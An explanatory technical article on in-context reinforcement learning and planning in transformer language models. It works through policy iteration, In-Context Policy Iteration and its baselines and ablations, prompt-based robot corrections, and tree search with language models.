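# In-context reinforcement learning and simulated planning in transformer language models

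## Reinforcement learning, transformers and learning from context

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error, coming to favour actions that earn more reward. In most such systems, a training algorithm produces this change by adjusting the weights, the numbers that determine what a neural network computes, after each batch of experience. But a transformer, the kind of network behind today's large language models, can also improve without any change to its weights when its input includes a record of its earlier attempts and their rewards. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning, and they disagree about what happens inside the network. It might be running something close to a textbook learning algorithm over the record, or it might be reproducing parts of the record that fit the current situation. Distinguishing these possibilities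 requires some vocabulary from reinforcement learning and a rough picture of how a transformer uses its input.

### Tasks, values and regret

The standard mathematical description of a task is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability p(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward R(s, a). "Markov" means that what comes next depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy for one attempt, or episode, produces a trajectory, which is the record of states, actions and rewards. The simplest case is the bandit, named after the slot machine. It has one state and several actions, called arms, and each arm gives rewards at its own unknown rate.

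An agent usually cares about more than the next reward. The return adds up everything from now on:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, γ is 0.99 and the agent gets a single reward of 1 at the end. The reward is worth 0.86 if the agent takes 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it takes 17.

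The Q-value Qπ(s, a) is the return to expect after taking action a in state s and following policy π from then on. The value of a state, Vπ(s), is the same expectation when π picks the first action as well. A one-step rule connects them, with the sum running over possible next states:

Qπ(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) Vπ(s′)

Regret measures how much reward an agent loses while it is learning. It is the difference between the expected reward of the best possible policy and that of the agent, summed over all steps. An agent that settles early on a second-best arm accumulates regret for as long as it plays. Avoiding this requires exploration, which means choosing actions that give up some immediate reward to gain information.

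### Policy iteration on three states

Policy iteration (Howard, 1960) finds the best policy by repeating two steps. Policy evaluation computes the Q-values of the current policy. Greedy improvement then changes the policy to take the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

Suppose an agent can go left or right in a corridor of three rooms, A, B and C. If it goes left in A, it hits the wall, stays in A and gets a reward of 1. If it goes right in C, it also hits the wall, stays in C and gets a reward of 6. Every other move gives no reward. Let γ be 0.5, and let the starting policy be "always left".

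Under that policy, the agent in A receives a reward of 1 on every step, so V(A) = 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. From B it takes one step with no reward to reach A, so V(B) = ½ × 2 = 1, and likewise V(C) = ½ × 1 = ½. With these values, going right once from C and left thereafter gives 6 + ½ × ½ = 6.25, against 0.5 for going left immediately, so the policy in C changes to right. In B, going right leads to C, whose value under the old policy is only ½, so right gives 0.25 against 1 for left, and the policy in B stays the same. The remaining rounds work the same way.

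| Round | Policy in A, B, C | Q in A (left / right) | Q in B (left / right) | Q in C (left / right) | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left, left, left | 2 / 0.5 | 1 / 0.25 | 0.5 / 6.25 | C to right |
| 2 | left, left, right | 2 / 0.5 | 1 / 6 | 0.5 / 12 | B to right |
| 3 | left, right, right | 2 / 3 | 1 / 6 | 3 / 12 | A to right |
| 4 | right, right, right | 2.5 / 3 | 1.5 / 6 | 3 / 12 | none |

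The large reward in C changes the choice in B one round later and the choice in A one round after that. No round can make the policy worse. Taking the greedy action once and then returning to the old policy is at least as good as following the old policy throughout. The same holds at each later step, so following the new policy throughout is also at least as good. There are only 2³ = 8 policies that pick one definite action in each room, so the process has to stop. It stops when the policy is already greedy with respect to its own Q-values, which means the policy is optimal.

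All of this happened on paper. The agent never took a step, because the rules of the corridor were available from the start. Usually they are not, and then there are two ways to go on. A model-based method uses experience to build a world model, something that predicts the next state and reward from a state and an action, and computes with that. It can run policy iteration on the model or simulate trajectories in it, known as rollouts. A model-free method skips the world model and adjusts its values or its policy directly. Temporal-difference learning is the standard example:

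V(s) ← V(s) + η(r + γV(s′) − V(s))

Here η is a small step size, and the bracket holds the difference between the old estimate and a new one based on a single step of experience. Suppose the agent's table has V(B) = 1 and V(C) = 12, and the agent moves from B to C and receives no reward. The one-step estimate is 0 + ½ × 12 = 6, the difference is 5, and with η = 0.1 the value stored for B rises to 1.5. The agent doesn't need to know where any other move would have led, but model-free methods may need a great many real steps to find a good policy.

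### How a transformer uses its context window

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which are fragments of text in a language model but can directly encode states, actions and rewards in a transformer built for control tasks. The context window is the stretch of tokens the model can process at once to produce its next output. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output.

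Each token enters as a vector, and the network revises the vectors layer by layer. A typical layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, and a small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. To carry out attention, the layer computes three vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value (which has nothing to do with expected reward). The weight of an earlier position j in the update of position i depends on how well the query at i matches the key at j:

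weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

where d is the length of the query and key vectors and the sum runs over all positions up to i. Position i then receives the average of the value vectors under these weights.

Two layers are enough for a simple kind of lookup. Suppose a sequence has "B right" near the beginning and ends in "B". The first layer can add information about the previous token to each token's vector, so that the vector for "right" also records that it came after B. The second layer can then match the final B to that record and copy "right" to the output. This lookup does not depend on whether going right led to a reward. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) discusses a richer possibility, in which information that early layers retrieve from the context changes the computation that later layers perform.

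The number of layers in a transformer limits how many consecutive steps it can compute in a single forward pass. Policy iteration on a long corridor can need many rounds, each building on the last, so a network that plans far ahead must either fit those rounds into its layers or write intermediate results as tokens and read them back.

### Learning in the context and learning in the weights

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026), a survey of agents in changing environments, uses two formulas to distinguish in-weights learning from in-context learning. In-weights learning replaces the weights θ with θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ), a small step that reduces the error L on recent experience. In-context learning keeps θ fixed and changes the context C in the policy π(a | o, C), where o is the current observation.

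A trained network normally relies on both its context and its weights, and separating the two takes a deliberate test. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) does this in a tiny transformer that completes pairs of tokens, some common in training and some rare. One probe uses only rare tokens and shows the needed pair in the context, so the network has to look it up. The other uses only common tokens and leaves the pair out, so only statistics stored in the weights can help.

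Although the weights do not change, the context acts like a temporary weight update. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proved that a forward pass with context gives the same result as one without it after a small, structured change to the feed-forward weights. This is true of transformers in general, and it does not show whether the temporary update resembles anything that a reinforcement learning algorithm would do. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) points out that a context memory starts afresh with each context and loses whatever falls outside the window, while training writes new data into the same limited store of weights that holds the old.

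Research on learning from context predates transformer language models. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) traces "fixed-weight learning" to work by Cotter, Conwell and Younger in the early 1990s and notes that in 2001 Hochreiter and colleagues trained a recurrent network to fit new functions from examples in its input.

### Three claims under one name

Work on in-context reinforcement learning makes three quite different claims, and evidence for one of them can leave the others untouched.

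One claim is about a program in which ordinary code runs the algorithm and calls a language model to fill in parts of it. A good example is In-Context Policy Iteration. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) describes it as using language models in place of the current policy, the transition rule and the reward rule. Such a system clearly performs policy iteration, because the loop is written in the code, but it remains uncertain how good the language models' predictions are.

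Another claim, about behaviour, is that the model's rewards rise over episodes as a learner's would, while its weights stay fixed and its record grows. Run and Ding define in-context reinforcement learning this way, adding that the context has to push later decisions in a useful direction. Their definition doesn't depend on how the network does this.

The most ambitious claim is that the forward pass itself carries out a known update, such as the temporal-difference rule, on the record in the context. Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025) lean towards this view in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. They use "in-context reinforcement learning" to mean a reinforcement learning algorithm, "known or unknown", that the forward pass hypothetically implements, and they treat rising rewards as a consequence of that algorithm. The two surveys of the field therefore define the term differently.

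*Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) infers the computation from the behaviour. It argues that because the test tasks can differ drastically from the training tasks, memory cannot explain the improvement, and a reinforcement learning process in the forward pass seems the only plausible explanation. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) argues against memory by citing a result from Algorithm Distillation, the method Laskin and colleagues used to train transformers on the learning histories of other agents. Their model also improved on new bandits whose best arms were the opposite of those in training.

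Reversed bandits rule out a fixed preference for certain arms, but they provide much less evidence about which algorithm the network uses. A bandit has one state, so there is nothing to look ahead to, and even a crude rule such as repeating any arm that gave a reward will increase the rewards. Moeini and colleagues suggest another explanation for older systems that generalised poorly. The network may identify which training task the current one resembles and then act as it would have acted there. This explanation doesn't fit reversed bandits well, but it remains plausible wherever test and training tasks are closely related.

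Evidence for the claim about computation has to come from the network itself. Moeini and colleagues report a proof by Wang and colleagues that some setting of the weights makes a transformer perform temporal-difference learning exactly. The proof shows that the architecture can perform the update, but not that a particular trained network has learned to do so. However, Wang and colleagues did find weights of the right form after training simplified transformers on many value-estimation tasks.

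### Planning and pattern imitation

Planning means choosing an action by computing the consequences of the alternatives. Pattern imitation means producing an action because similar ones appeared in the context or the training data, without computing its consequences. Knowing how a network was trained is not enough to tell which of the two it does. For example, a network trained to copy a planner's moves may have learned to compute consequences, since that can be the best way to predict the moves.

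The most natural way to test whether a model learns from rewards is to change them. In a crude version, where every reward in the record is false, a model that learns from rewards should start choosing the wrong actions, while one that only imitates should carry on as before. Kwon, Koh and colleagues tried this in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (2026), using a small language model, Qwen-3.5-9B, on coding problems and simulated science tasks. Flipping, randomising or deleting the rewards barely changed how much the model improved. Improvement in context is therefore weak evidence that a model uses its rewards, and even weaker evidence that it plans with them.

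Passing the crude test would not show planning, because a model-free learner also responds to rewards. The corridor allows a sharper test. Suppose the context describes how the corridor works and includes many successful walks from A through B to C. The reward in C then drops from 6 to 2, and the context shows the new reward once, in C. Recomputing gives V(C) = 4 and V(B) = 2, so going right from A is now worth 1 and going left is worth 2. A planner in A turns left immediately. An imitator goes right, as every successful walk did. A model-free learner with a table of stored values also goes right at first, and changes only after further experience has propagated the lower value back to A.

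When a task has a new layout or new names for the actions, a model can't rely on recalling solutions from training, but it can still succeed by imitating a good attempt in the context. The test is harder when the context contains no complete solution to copy. For example, one trajectory might show how to get from A to B and another how to get from B to C, so the agent has to combine them to get from A to C. Copying whole trajectories fails on this task, but temporal-difference learning can succeed without looking ahead. Success therefore shows that the model combined its evidence, but doesn't show that it looked ahead.

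The most direct evidence comes from intervening on the network's internal states. A researcher first looks for a pattern of activity that encodes, say, the expected reward in C, then overwrites it during a forward pass in A and checks which action the network chooses. If the network plans, lowering the encoded reward from 6 to 2 should change the action from right to left, even though the text of the context is unchanged. The intervention is necessary because finding the pattern shows only that the network encodes the reward, not that this information influences its actions.

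## Policy iteration run through prompts

When the rules of a task are unknown, a language model can try to infer them from examples, which makes policy iteration possible. *Large Language Models Can Implement Policy Iteration* (Brooks, Walls and colleagues, 2022; published at NeurIPS 2023) describes a system built on this idea, called In-Context Policy Iteration (ICPI). An outer program records everything the agent has experienced and copies excerpts into prompts. From these prompts, a language model predicts what an action would lead to and what the agent would do next. The program strings the predictions together into rollouts, adds up the predicted rewards and takes the action with the highest total. The model's weights stay fixed, so any improvement has to come from the growing record. The main experiments used Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, with a context window of 4,000 tokens.

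### Four queries for each simulated step

A buffer records the state, action, reward and next state for every real step, along with whether the episode ended. The program adds each episode to the buffer once it is over. Whenever the agent has to act, the program starts one rollout for each available action. The program sets the first action, and the model generates the rest of the rollout through four queries per simulated step, each with its own prompt.

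| The model predicts | Examples in the prompt | Balancing |
|---|---|---|
| whether the episode ends | past steps with the same action | as many steps that ended an episode as steps that did not |
| the reward | past steps with the same action and the same answer to the first query | equal numbers for each reward value |
| the next state | past steps with the same action that did not end an episode | none |
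| the next action | stretches of states and actions from the eight most recent episodes | none |

The program shuffles the examples, writes them out as Python code and cuts the prompt off at 4,000 tokens. A step to the left becomes `state = left()`, and lines such as `assert reward == 0` record the outcome. The model continues the text, and the program reads the prediction from the continuation.

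Selecting examples by action gives the model a simple pattern to continue. Brooks and colleagues illustrate this in the slides *LLMs Can Implement Policy Iteration*. If a prompt contains moves to the right from 2 to 3, from 6 to 7 and from 0 to 1, the model can infer that going right from 4 leads to 5, even if the agent has never made that move.

Balancing compensates for the rarity of some events. An eight-step episode, for example, has only one last step, so a random sample of steps could easily contain no endings, and the model would then almost certainly predict that the rollout continues. To prevent this, the program duplicates random members of the smaller group until the groups are equal in size.

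The query for the next action, by contrast, is meant to reproduce the agent's current policy. Its prompt contains runs of consecutive steps because Brooks and colleagues expected these to convey the policy's logic better than isolated steps. It draws on recent episodes because these generally come from better policies.

The rollout stops when the model predicts the end of the episode. The discounted sum of the predicted rewards is the estimated Q-value of the first action. The program makes only one rollout per action, then executes the action with the highest estimate (the argmax), breaking ties at random.

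### One decision on an eight-state chain

The simplest test task, Chain, has eight states in a row, numbered 0 to 7. The agent can go left, go right or try the goal. Trying the goal always ends the episode, with a reward of 1 in state 4 and 0 elsewhere. Episodes also end after eight steps. Let γ be 0.8, as in Brooks and colleagues' evaluation.

Suppose the agent is in state 2, and its recent episodes are good enough that the simulated policy heads for state 4 and tries the goal there. If the model makes no mistakes, the three rollouts are:

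- Right: the simulated agent moves to 3, then to 4, and tries the goal. The reward comes on the third step, so the estimate is 0.8² = 0.64.
- Left: it moves to 1, turns round, passes through 2 and 3 to reach 4, and tries the goal. The reward comes on the fifth step, so the estimate is 0.8⁴ = 0.41.
- Try goal: the episode ends at once without a reward, so the estimate is 0.

The program therefore goes right. Left still scores 0.41 because the simulated policy corrects the bad first move. Without discounting, the two directions would tie.

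This method doesn't work until the agent has its first success, because every example in the reward prompt has a reward of 0 before then. The model therefore predicts a reward of 0 everywhere, all the estimates tie, and the agent chooses actions at random. This phase is short on Chain because the agent starts in a random state and, acting at random, tries the goal in state 4 in about one episode in eight.

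ICPI needs many model calls. The rollouts from state 2 have three, five and one steps, so at four queries per step the decision takes 36 calls. It takes 30 if the program skips the queries for a next state and next action once a rollout has ended. If every rollout runs for eight steps, a decision takes 3 × 8 × 4 = 96 calls, each with a prompt of up to 4,000 tokens.

### How better behaviour improves the simulations

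The quality of a rollout's estimate is limited by the policy it simulates. Suppose the buffer contains one success, so the model predicts all rewards and moves correctly, but the agent mostly went left in recent episodes. The simulated policy then goes left everywhere. Going right from state 3 leads to state 4, but the simulated agent immediately moves left again without trying the goal, so the estimate for going right is 0.

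In state 4, the estimate for trying the goal is 1 regardless of the simulated policy, so the agent always takes this action when it happens to reach that state. Recent episodes soon contain examples of the action, and the simulated policy begins to take it too. The table shows how the estimates change as the simulated policy improves.

| Simulated policy | State 4 (left / right / try) | State 3 (left / right / try) | State 2 (left / right / try) |
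|---|---|---|---|
| left everywhere | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| tries the goal in 4, otherwise left | 0 / 0.64 / 1 | 0 / 0.8 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| also goes right in 3 | 0.64 / 0.64 / 1 | 0 / 0.8 / 0 | 0 / 0.64 / 0 |
| goes right in every state below 4 | 0.64 / 0.64 / 1 | 0.51 / 0.8 / 0 | 0.41 / 0.64 / 0 |

The reward spreads backwards one state at a time, as it did in the corridor. A language model can also speed this up. If the recent episodes show the agent going right in states 2 and 3, the model may simulate the same move in states 0 and 1 before the agent has found it there.

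Brooks and colleagues describe this as a cycle in which the argmax improves the behaviour, the buffer stores the improved behaviour, the prompt passes it to the simulated policy, and the argmax improves on that policy. They assume that a model prompted with episodes from several policies will act roughly like the average of those policies.

This assumption makes the guarantee weaker than that of exact policy iteration. Taking the greedy action improves on the policy that the rollouts simulate, which in ICPI is a blend of the last eight episodes. The new policy should be at least as good as that blend, but it can be worse than the most recent policy. Progress can also stall for a while. In one early rollout that Brooks and colleagues reproduce, the agent correctly steps right towards the goal, but the simulated policy then goes left for the rest of the episode because the agent had mostly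 gone left before.

### Six toy tasks and three baselines

Brooks and colleagues tested ICPI on six small tasks.

| Task | Actions | Reward | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | left, right, try goal | 1 for trying the goal in state 4 | the simplest task |
| Distractor Chain | left, right, try goal | 1 for trying the goal in state 4 | each state comes with a second, random number |
| Maze | up, down, left, right | 1 for reaching a goal square on a 3 × 3 grid | obstacles and two dimensions |
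| Mini Catch | left, right, stay | 1 for catching a falling ball | successful episodes can include moves away from the ball |
| Mini Invaders | left, right, shoot | 1 for each of two aliens shot down | shooting one alien is good but not optimal |
| Point-Mass | accelerate, decelerate | 1 for coming to rest near the middle of a line | positions are continuous |

Brooks and colleagues ran each experiment four times with different random seeds and measured regret. ICPI was the only method in the main comparison that learned a good policy on all six tasks. According to their slides, it went from random to near-optimal behaviour within hundreds of real steps. Two conventional methods could take several thousand steps on all but the simplest tasks, even with well-chosen settings. These were Q-learning, which keeps a table of Q-values and updates it after every real step, and proximal policy optimisation,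 which trains a neural network.

One of the three baselines in the main comparison, "Matching Model", keeps the buffer, the rollouts and the argmax but replaces the language model with a lookup. It searches the buffer for the latest occurrence of the current state, together with the current action where that matters, and returns what happened then. If it finds no match, the rollout stops. This baseline tests whether the outer program could solve the tasks with a plain memory, and its failure on some of them suggests that the language model contributes by generalising to situations that are not in the buffer. In Point-Mass, for example, the program writes positions to two decimal places, which allows about 1,200 different starting positions, so exact matches are rare.

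"Tabular Q" is a version of Q-learning with fixed settings, and it tests whether the tasks are so small that any learner would master them quickly. Each new estimate replaces the old one, and all entries start at 1, which makes untried actions look attractive. Tabular Q cannot generalise. The random number in Distractor Chain turns 8 states into 64, so the table grows from 24 entries to 192, although the task is no harder.

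The third baseline, "No argmax", is the most relevant to distinguishing planning from pattern imitation. It acts at random until it has had three successes, then prompts the language model with successful episodes and executes whatever action the model produces, without any rollouts. Brooks and colleagues even gave it extra information, a threshold for each task that defines which episodes count as successes. It still performed worse than ICPI, which is evidence that copying successes does not explain ICPI's performance.

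One reason is that an imitator may copy detours. An episode on Chain that goes from 2 to 1 before turning towards the goal counts as a full success, because the threshold ignores discounting. Taking the argmax avoids this detour, because its discounted value is 0.41, compared with 0.64 for going straight to the goal.

On Mini Invaders, however, the comparison is not a fair test of imitation. Brooks and colleagues report that "No argmax" had only one or two successes by the end of training. It needed three before it started to imitate, so it must have acted at random throughout. ICPI meanwhile learned to shoot down one alien and built on that to shoot down both. This shows the benefit of learning from partial success, but an imitator that copied the best episodes so far, whatever their reward, could have benefited too. Brooks and colleagues did not include such a baseline.

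### Ablations and hints

Brooks and colleagues tested four main ablations of ICPI, variants that each remove or change one part of the system to find out what it contributes. One left out the balancing, and another allowed examples that did not match the predicted ending. A third used sixteen recent episodes for the simulated policy instead of eight. The fourth left out hints, which are extra information in the prompts. Some variants did as well as the full system on several tasks, but none did so on all six.

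Another ablation, run only on Chain, replaced each of the four kinds of prediction in turn with random valid answers. The agent failed to learn in every case. The most interesting case is the next action, because the program could still compare rollouts and take the argmax, but the simulated policy no longer improved with the agent's behaviour. This failure fits the idea that ICPI depends on the whole cycle, but it isn't conclusive, since a single rollout with random actions also gives a very noisy estimate.

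The researchers wrote the hints by hand and added them after finding that Codex could not reliably predict rewards, endings and next states on some of the harder tasks. They tried several versions of the hints on those tasks. In Chain, the hint compares the current state with the goal, as in `state == 6 and state != 4`. In Mini Catch, it gives the horizontal positions of the paddle and the ball and shows which is larger. During a rollout, the model has to write the hint for each new state itself, so it can get the comparison wrong.

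These hints supply some of what the agent is supposed to learn. The number 4 appears in every Chain prompt before the agent has earned any reward, although the model still needs an example of a reward to learn what happens at 4. In Distractor Chain, the agent is supposed to discover that the second number is irrelevant. But the hint always compares the current state with a goal that has the same second number, so (6, 3) is compared with (4, 3), and a state ending in 7 would be compared with a goal ending in 7. This nearly reveals that only the first number matters.

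Brooks and colleagues chose Codex to rule out in-weights learning, reasoning that nobody had trained it on these tasks. That excludes memorised solutions, but not other useful knowledge. Codex learned from 179 GB of GitHub code, where functions named `left()` and `right()` often decrease and increase a position, so it may have predicted the moves partly from its weights. Giving the actions meaningless names would have separated this knowledge from what Codex learned from the prompt, but none of the reported ablations does this.

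### Whether the language model implements policy iteration

Ordinary code runs most of the ICPI algorithm. It stores the experience, chooses and balances the examples, starts a rollout for every action, adds up the rewards and takes the argmax. Each query to the language model covers only a single step and doesn't require it to compare two actions. The model could answer every query without representing value.

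Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, distinguish language models that themselves implement a reinforcement learning algorithm from algorithms that people implement using language models. ICPI is clearly the second kind, although the title of Brooks and colleagues' paper suggests the first. NeurIPS listed an early version in 2022 as *In-Context Policy Iteration*, which describes the system better. Liu and colleagues write that ICPI is, to their knowledge, one of the earliest language agents designed after a reinforcement learning algorithm.

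ICPI plans, since it computes the consequences of each action before choosing one. Unlike the small model that Kwon and colleagues tested, it cannot ignore rewards, because the program adds them up. It could also do well on the sharper corridor test, where the reward in room C drops from 6 to 2. If the model predicted the new reward correctly but the simulated policy still copied the old walks to C, going left from A would score 1.5 and going right would score 1, so the agent would turn left at once. However, the buffer keeps all past experience, and the program shuffles the examples and balances them by reward. The prompt would then contain the old reward for C as often as the new one, with nothing to indicate which was current, so the model might predict the old reward even though the planning was sound.

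ICPI is a sampled approximation of policy iteration. It estimates Q-values for the agent's current state, from one rollout per action, rather than calculating them exactly for every state. It stores its policy only in the examples of recent behaviour.

In the 2022 version, Brooks and colleagues argued that a sufficiently accurate model would make the rollouts unbiased estimates of value, so that ICPI would implement policy iteration, "a method which is proven to converge". But an unbiased estimate is right only on average, and the classic convergence proof relies on exact values. Suppose the simulated policy tries the goal in state 4 half the time and otherwise never gets a reward. Going right from state 3 is then worth 0.4 on average, but a single rollout gives either 0.8 or 0. When it gives 0, which happens half the time, the best action ties with the others and the agent chooses at random.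 The problem disappears when both the task and the simulated policy are deterministic. The toy tasks come close to this because most of their moves have fixed outcomes and the experiments used a low sampling temperature, which makes the model pick its most likely answer nearly every time.

Even then, a single wrong prediction can make a good action look worthless. In one rollout from state 5 on Chain, the simulated agent went left into state 4 and then moved on without trying the goal, so going left got an estimated value of 0 when it was worth 0.8. The next section covers how such errors build up over longer rollouts.

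### Later tests of the method

The experiments with Codex are now mainly of historical interest. Brooks and colleagues called the results "quite modest" in 2022, and only the largest of the five models they compared learned consistently. They expected the method to work on harder tasks with better models. Later work shows that success on harder tasks depends on more than the quality of the predictions.

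Arumugam and Griffiths ran ICPI with a stronger model, GPT-4o, on two guessing games (a combination lock and Wordle). ICPI never found a reward, so it acted at random throughout. A better model doesn't help, because when every reward in the prompt is zero, the model has no basis for predicting anything else. ICPI was also so slow and expensive that they ran it only 10 times on Wordle, compared with 40 times for the other methods.

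Dong, Duan and Zhang (2025), in *Enhancing Decision-Making of Large Language Models via Actor-Critic*, used ICPI as a baseline with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. One set of tasks involved household chores in a text-based world, and the other involved moving around a grid and handling objects. Their own method did better on both. It also simulates the future after each candidate action, but it doesn't predict rewards. Instead it compares how likely the language model is to describe the action as "GOOD" and as "BAD", and takes the logarithm of the ratio as the Q-value. It then combines this with the probability that the model originally gave to the action:

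π_new(a) ∝ π_model(a) · exp(α Q(a))

With α = 0, the agent follows the model's action preferences. As α grows, the rule approaches the argmax in ICPI. The difference matters most when the estimates tie, because ICPI then chooses at random, whereas this rule falls back on the action the model originally rated most plausible. An ablation that used only the Q-values did worse than the combination, so the model's preferences contained useful information that the simulations missed.

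This comparison is weak evidence about policy iteration, though. In Dong and colleagues' setting, the agent has one attempt at each task and gets a reward only at the end. ICPI improves by using the results of earlier episodes in later ones, which it could not do here. The experiment mainly tests whether simulated rewards are a good guide to a first attempt.

### Learning corrections for a robot

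*In-Context Iterative Policy Improvement for Dynamic Manipulation* (Van der Merwe and Jha, 2025) applies prompt-based policy improvement to robots. NeurIPS listed the paper as *In-Context Policy Iteration for Dynamic Manipulation*, and its method, In-Context Policy Improvement, has the same initials as ICPI. But the method works quite differently from ICPI, and the paper does not cite Brooks and colleagues.

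In one of the tasks, a robot arm has to strike a puck so that it slides to a target. Each strike has an angle, a length and a duration. The size of the puck and the friction of the table are unknown, so the robot makes an attempt and measures how far the puck ended up from the target, and GPT-4o then proposes a correction to the strike. Its prompt contains 20 examples, each consisting of a strike, the resulting error and the correction that would have solved the task. The program picks the 20 examples closest to the current strike and error from a collection of about 300, and puts the closest last. The robot applies the model's correction and tries again, up to 20 times.

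The good corrections come from outside the model, and this method uses no rollouts, Q-values or argmax. In simulation, Van der Merwe and Jha found a successful strike for each practice task by brute-force search, and the correction is the difference between that strike and a failed one. For the physical robot, where such a search would take too long, they treated the place where a ball had stopped as if it had been the target. Every example therefore contains a correct answer, and the model has to apply the pattern to a new case. This is much closer to imitation than to planning, even though the robot's performance improves from one attempt to the next.

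The results make it possible to compare a language model with a simple statistical method given the same examples, which Brooks and colleagues did not do. The table gives the best attempt's distance from the target, averaged over 100 simulated tasks of each kind. In the rope tasks, the robot swings a rope so that its tip passes through a target point.

| Method | Puck, unknown size and friction | Puck, varying target | Rope, unknown lengths | Rope, varying target |
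|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with 20 examples | 0.013 | 0.025 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Linear fit to 20 examples | 0.053 | 0.022 | 0.042 | 0.006 |
| Random adjustments | 0.037 | 0.077 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Language model with a description of the task | 0.029 | 0.102 | 0.027 | 0.022 |

The language model with examples was the only method that did well on all four tasks, although the linear fit was about as good for the puck with varying targets, and random adjustments matched it for the rope of unknown length. On a physical robot that rolled a ball across a billiard table, the language model's average error over ten tasks was 17 pixels in the camera image, compared with 34 for the linear fit. All this took about 300 examples, whereas an earlier specialised system for the rope task needed 54 million.

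The last row of the table gives the results without examples of good corrections. The prompt described the physical set-up in words and listed the robot's previous attempts with their errors, and the model had to infer what to change. In a sample exchange that Van der Merwe and Jha print, the model went back to a strike that had twice left the puck 0.654 short of the target, even though a later, gentler strike had missed by only 0.155.

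The form of the examples also affected the results, much as the hints did for Codex. When the prompt gave the puck's final position and the target as separate numbers instead of the difference between them, the average miss with varying targets rose from 0.025 to 0.055, although both versions contain the same information. The change made results worse on three of the four simulated tasks and better on the rope of unknown length.

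## Planning with simulated outcomes and written search

In-Context Policy Iteration simulates one future per action, so a single bad prediction can lead to a bad decision. A planner can instead simulate many futures, most of them for the actions that look promising. With a language model, either an outer program can manage the search and prompt the model to predict the result of each action, or the model can write out the whole search itself, including dead ends. In most studies of either approach, the prompt states the rules and the goal, so the studies measure planning without any learning from rewards.

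### Tree search run by an outer program

Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, introduced a system called Reasoning via Planning (RAP). Its planning test is Blocksworld, a classic puzzle in which an agent rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. RAP uses Monte Carlo tree search. Each node of the tree is an arrangement of blocks, described in words, and each branch is a move. The search repeats four phases:

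- Selection: the program starts from the current arrangement and follows branches until it reaches a node that has none yet.
- Expansion: the program adds a branch for each possible move, and the language model predicts the arrangement that each move would produce.
- Simulation: the program plays on from there, always taking the move with the highest immediate reward, while the model predicts each result. It stops at the goal or at a depth limit.
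- Back-propagation: the program updates the Q-value of every move along the path, using the rewards that came after it.

In the selection phase, the program takes the move with the highest score:

score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + w √(ln N(s) / N(s, a))

N(s) is the number of times the search has visited node s, N(s, a) is the number of times it has tried move a there, and w sets the weight of exploration. Suppose w is 1 and the search has visited a node ten times. It has tried one move eight times, with a Q-value of 0.6, and another twice, with a Q-value of 0.4. Their scores are 1.14 and 1.47, so the search tries the second move next, although the first has the higher Q-value. The second move's exploration bonus shrinks as the search tries it more, and if its Q-value stays low, the search returns to the first.

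The rewards in RAP are part of the simulation. One is the log probability the language model gives the move. The other grows with the number of goal conditions the predicted arrangement meets, with a very large bonus for meeting all of them.

The table shows the share of problems solved, by the minimum number of moves needed.

| Method | 2 moves | 4 moves | 6 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B writes one plan | 17% | 2% | 0% |
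| LLaMA-33B writes ten plans, any may be correct | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B with RAP, 20 iterations | 100% | 88% | 42% |
| GPT-4 writes one plan | 50% | 63% | 40% |

Ten attempts hardly helped the smaller model, so RAP's advantage doesn't come simply from trying more often. However, RAP also used ordinary code to offer only legal moves and check each predicted arrangement against the goal, while the models that wrote plans directly had to do both unaided. Besides making predictions, the language model supplied preferences among moves, which Hao and colleagues found essential for guiding the search. A six-move problem can have as many as 5⁶ = 15,625 possible sequences, far too many for 20 undirected iterations.

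RAP did worse on longer problems. With the larger Llama-2 70B, ten iterations and example problems of mixed lengths, it solved 74% of six-move problems but only 17% of ten-move problems and 9% of twelve-move problems. Longer problems have a larger search tree and require more correct predictions.

A specially trained model can make those predictions almost perfectly. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, trained a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters only on text game records. Given a chess position and a move, the model writes the new position, lists the legal moves and estimates the chance of winning after each. It learned these estimates from a conventional chess engine. The outer program therefore needs no engine of its own. It also skips the simulation phase, because it uses the model's estimate for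 a new position instead of playing the game to the end.

The model had an estimated Elo rating of 2923 without search, 2988 with 100 simulations per move, and 3209 with 2,000. With 2,000 simulations, it would be expected to score about 84% against the version without search, which was rated 286 points lower. Memorised games cannot explain the results, because almost none of the positions between moves 20 and 50 had occurred in training. But the model was already very strong without search, so most of its strength came from judgements stored in its weights.

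### How errors build up

Suppose a model predicts each step correctly with probability p, independently of the others. An n-step rollout is then wholly right with probability pⁿ.

| Accuracy per step | 3 steps | 8 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 22% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 95% | 86% | 66% | 21% |
| 99% | 97% | 92% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% | 97% |

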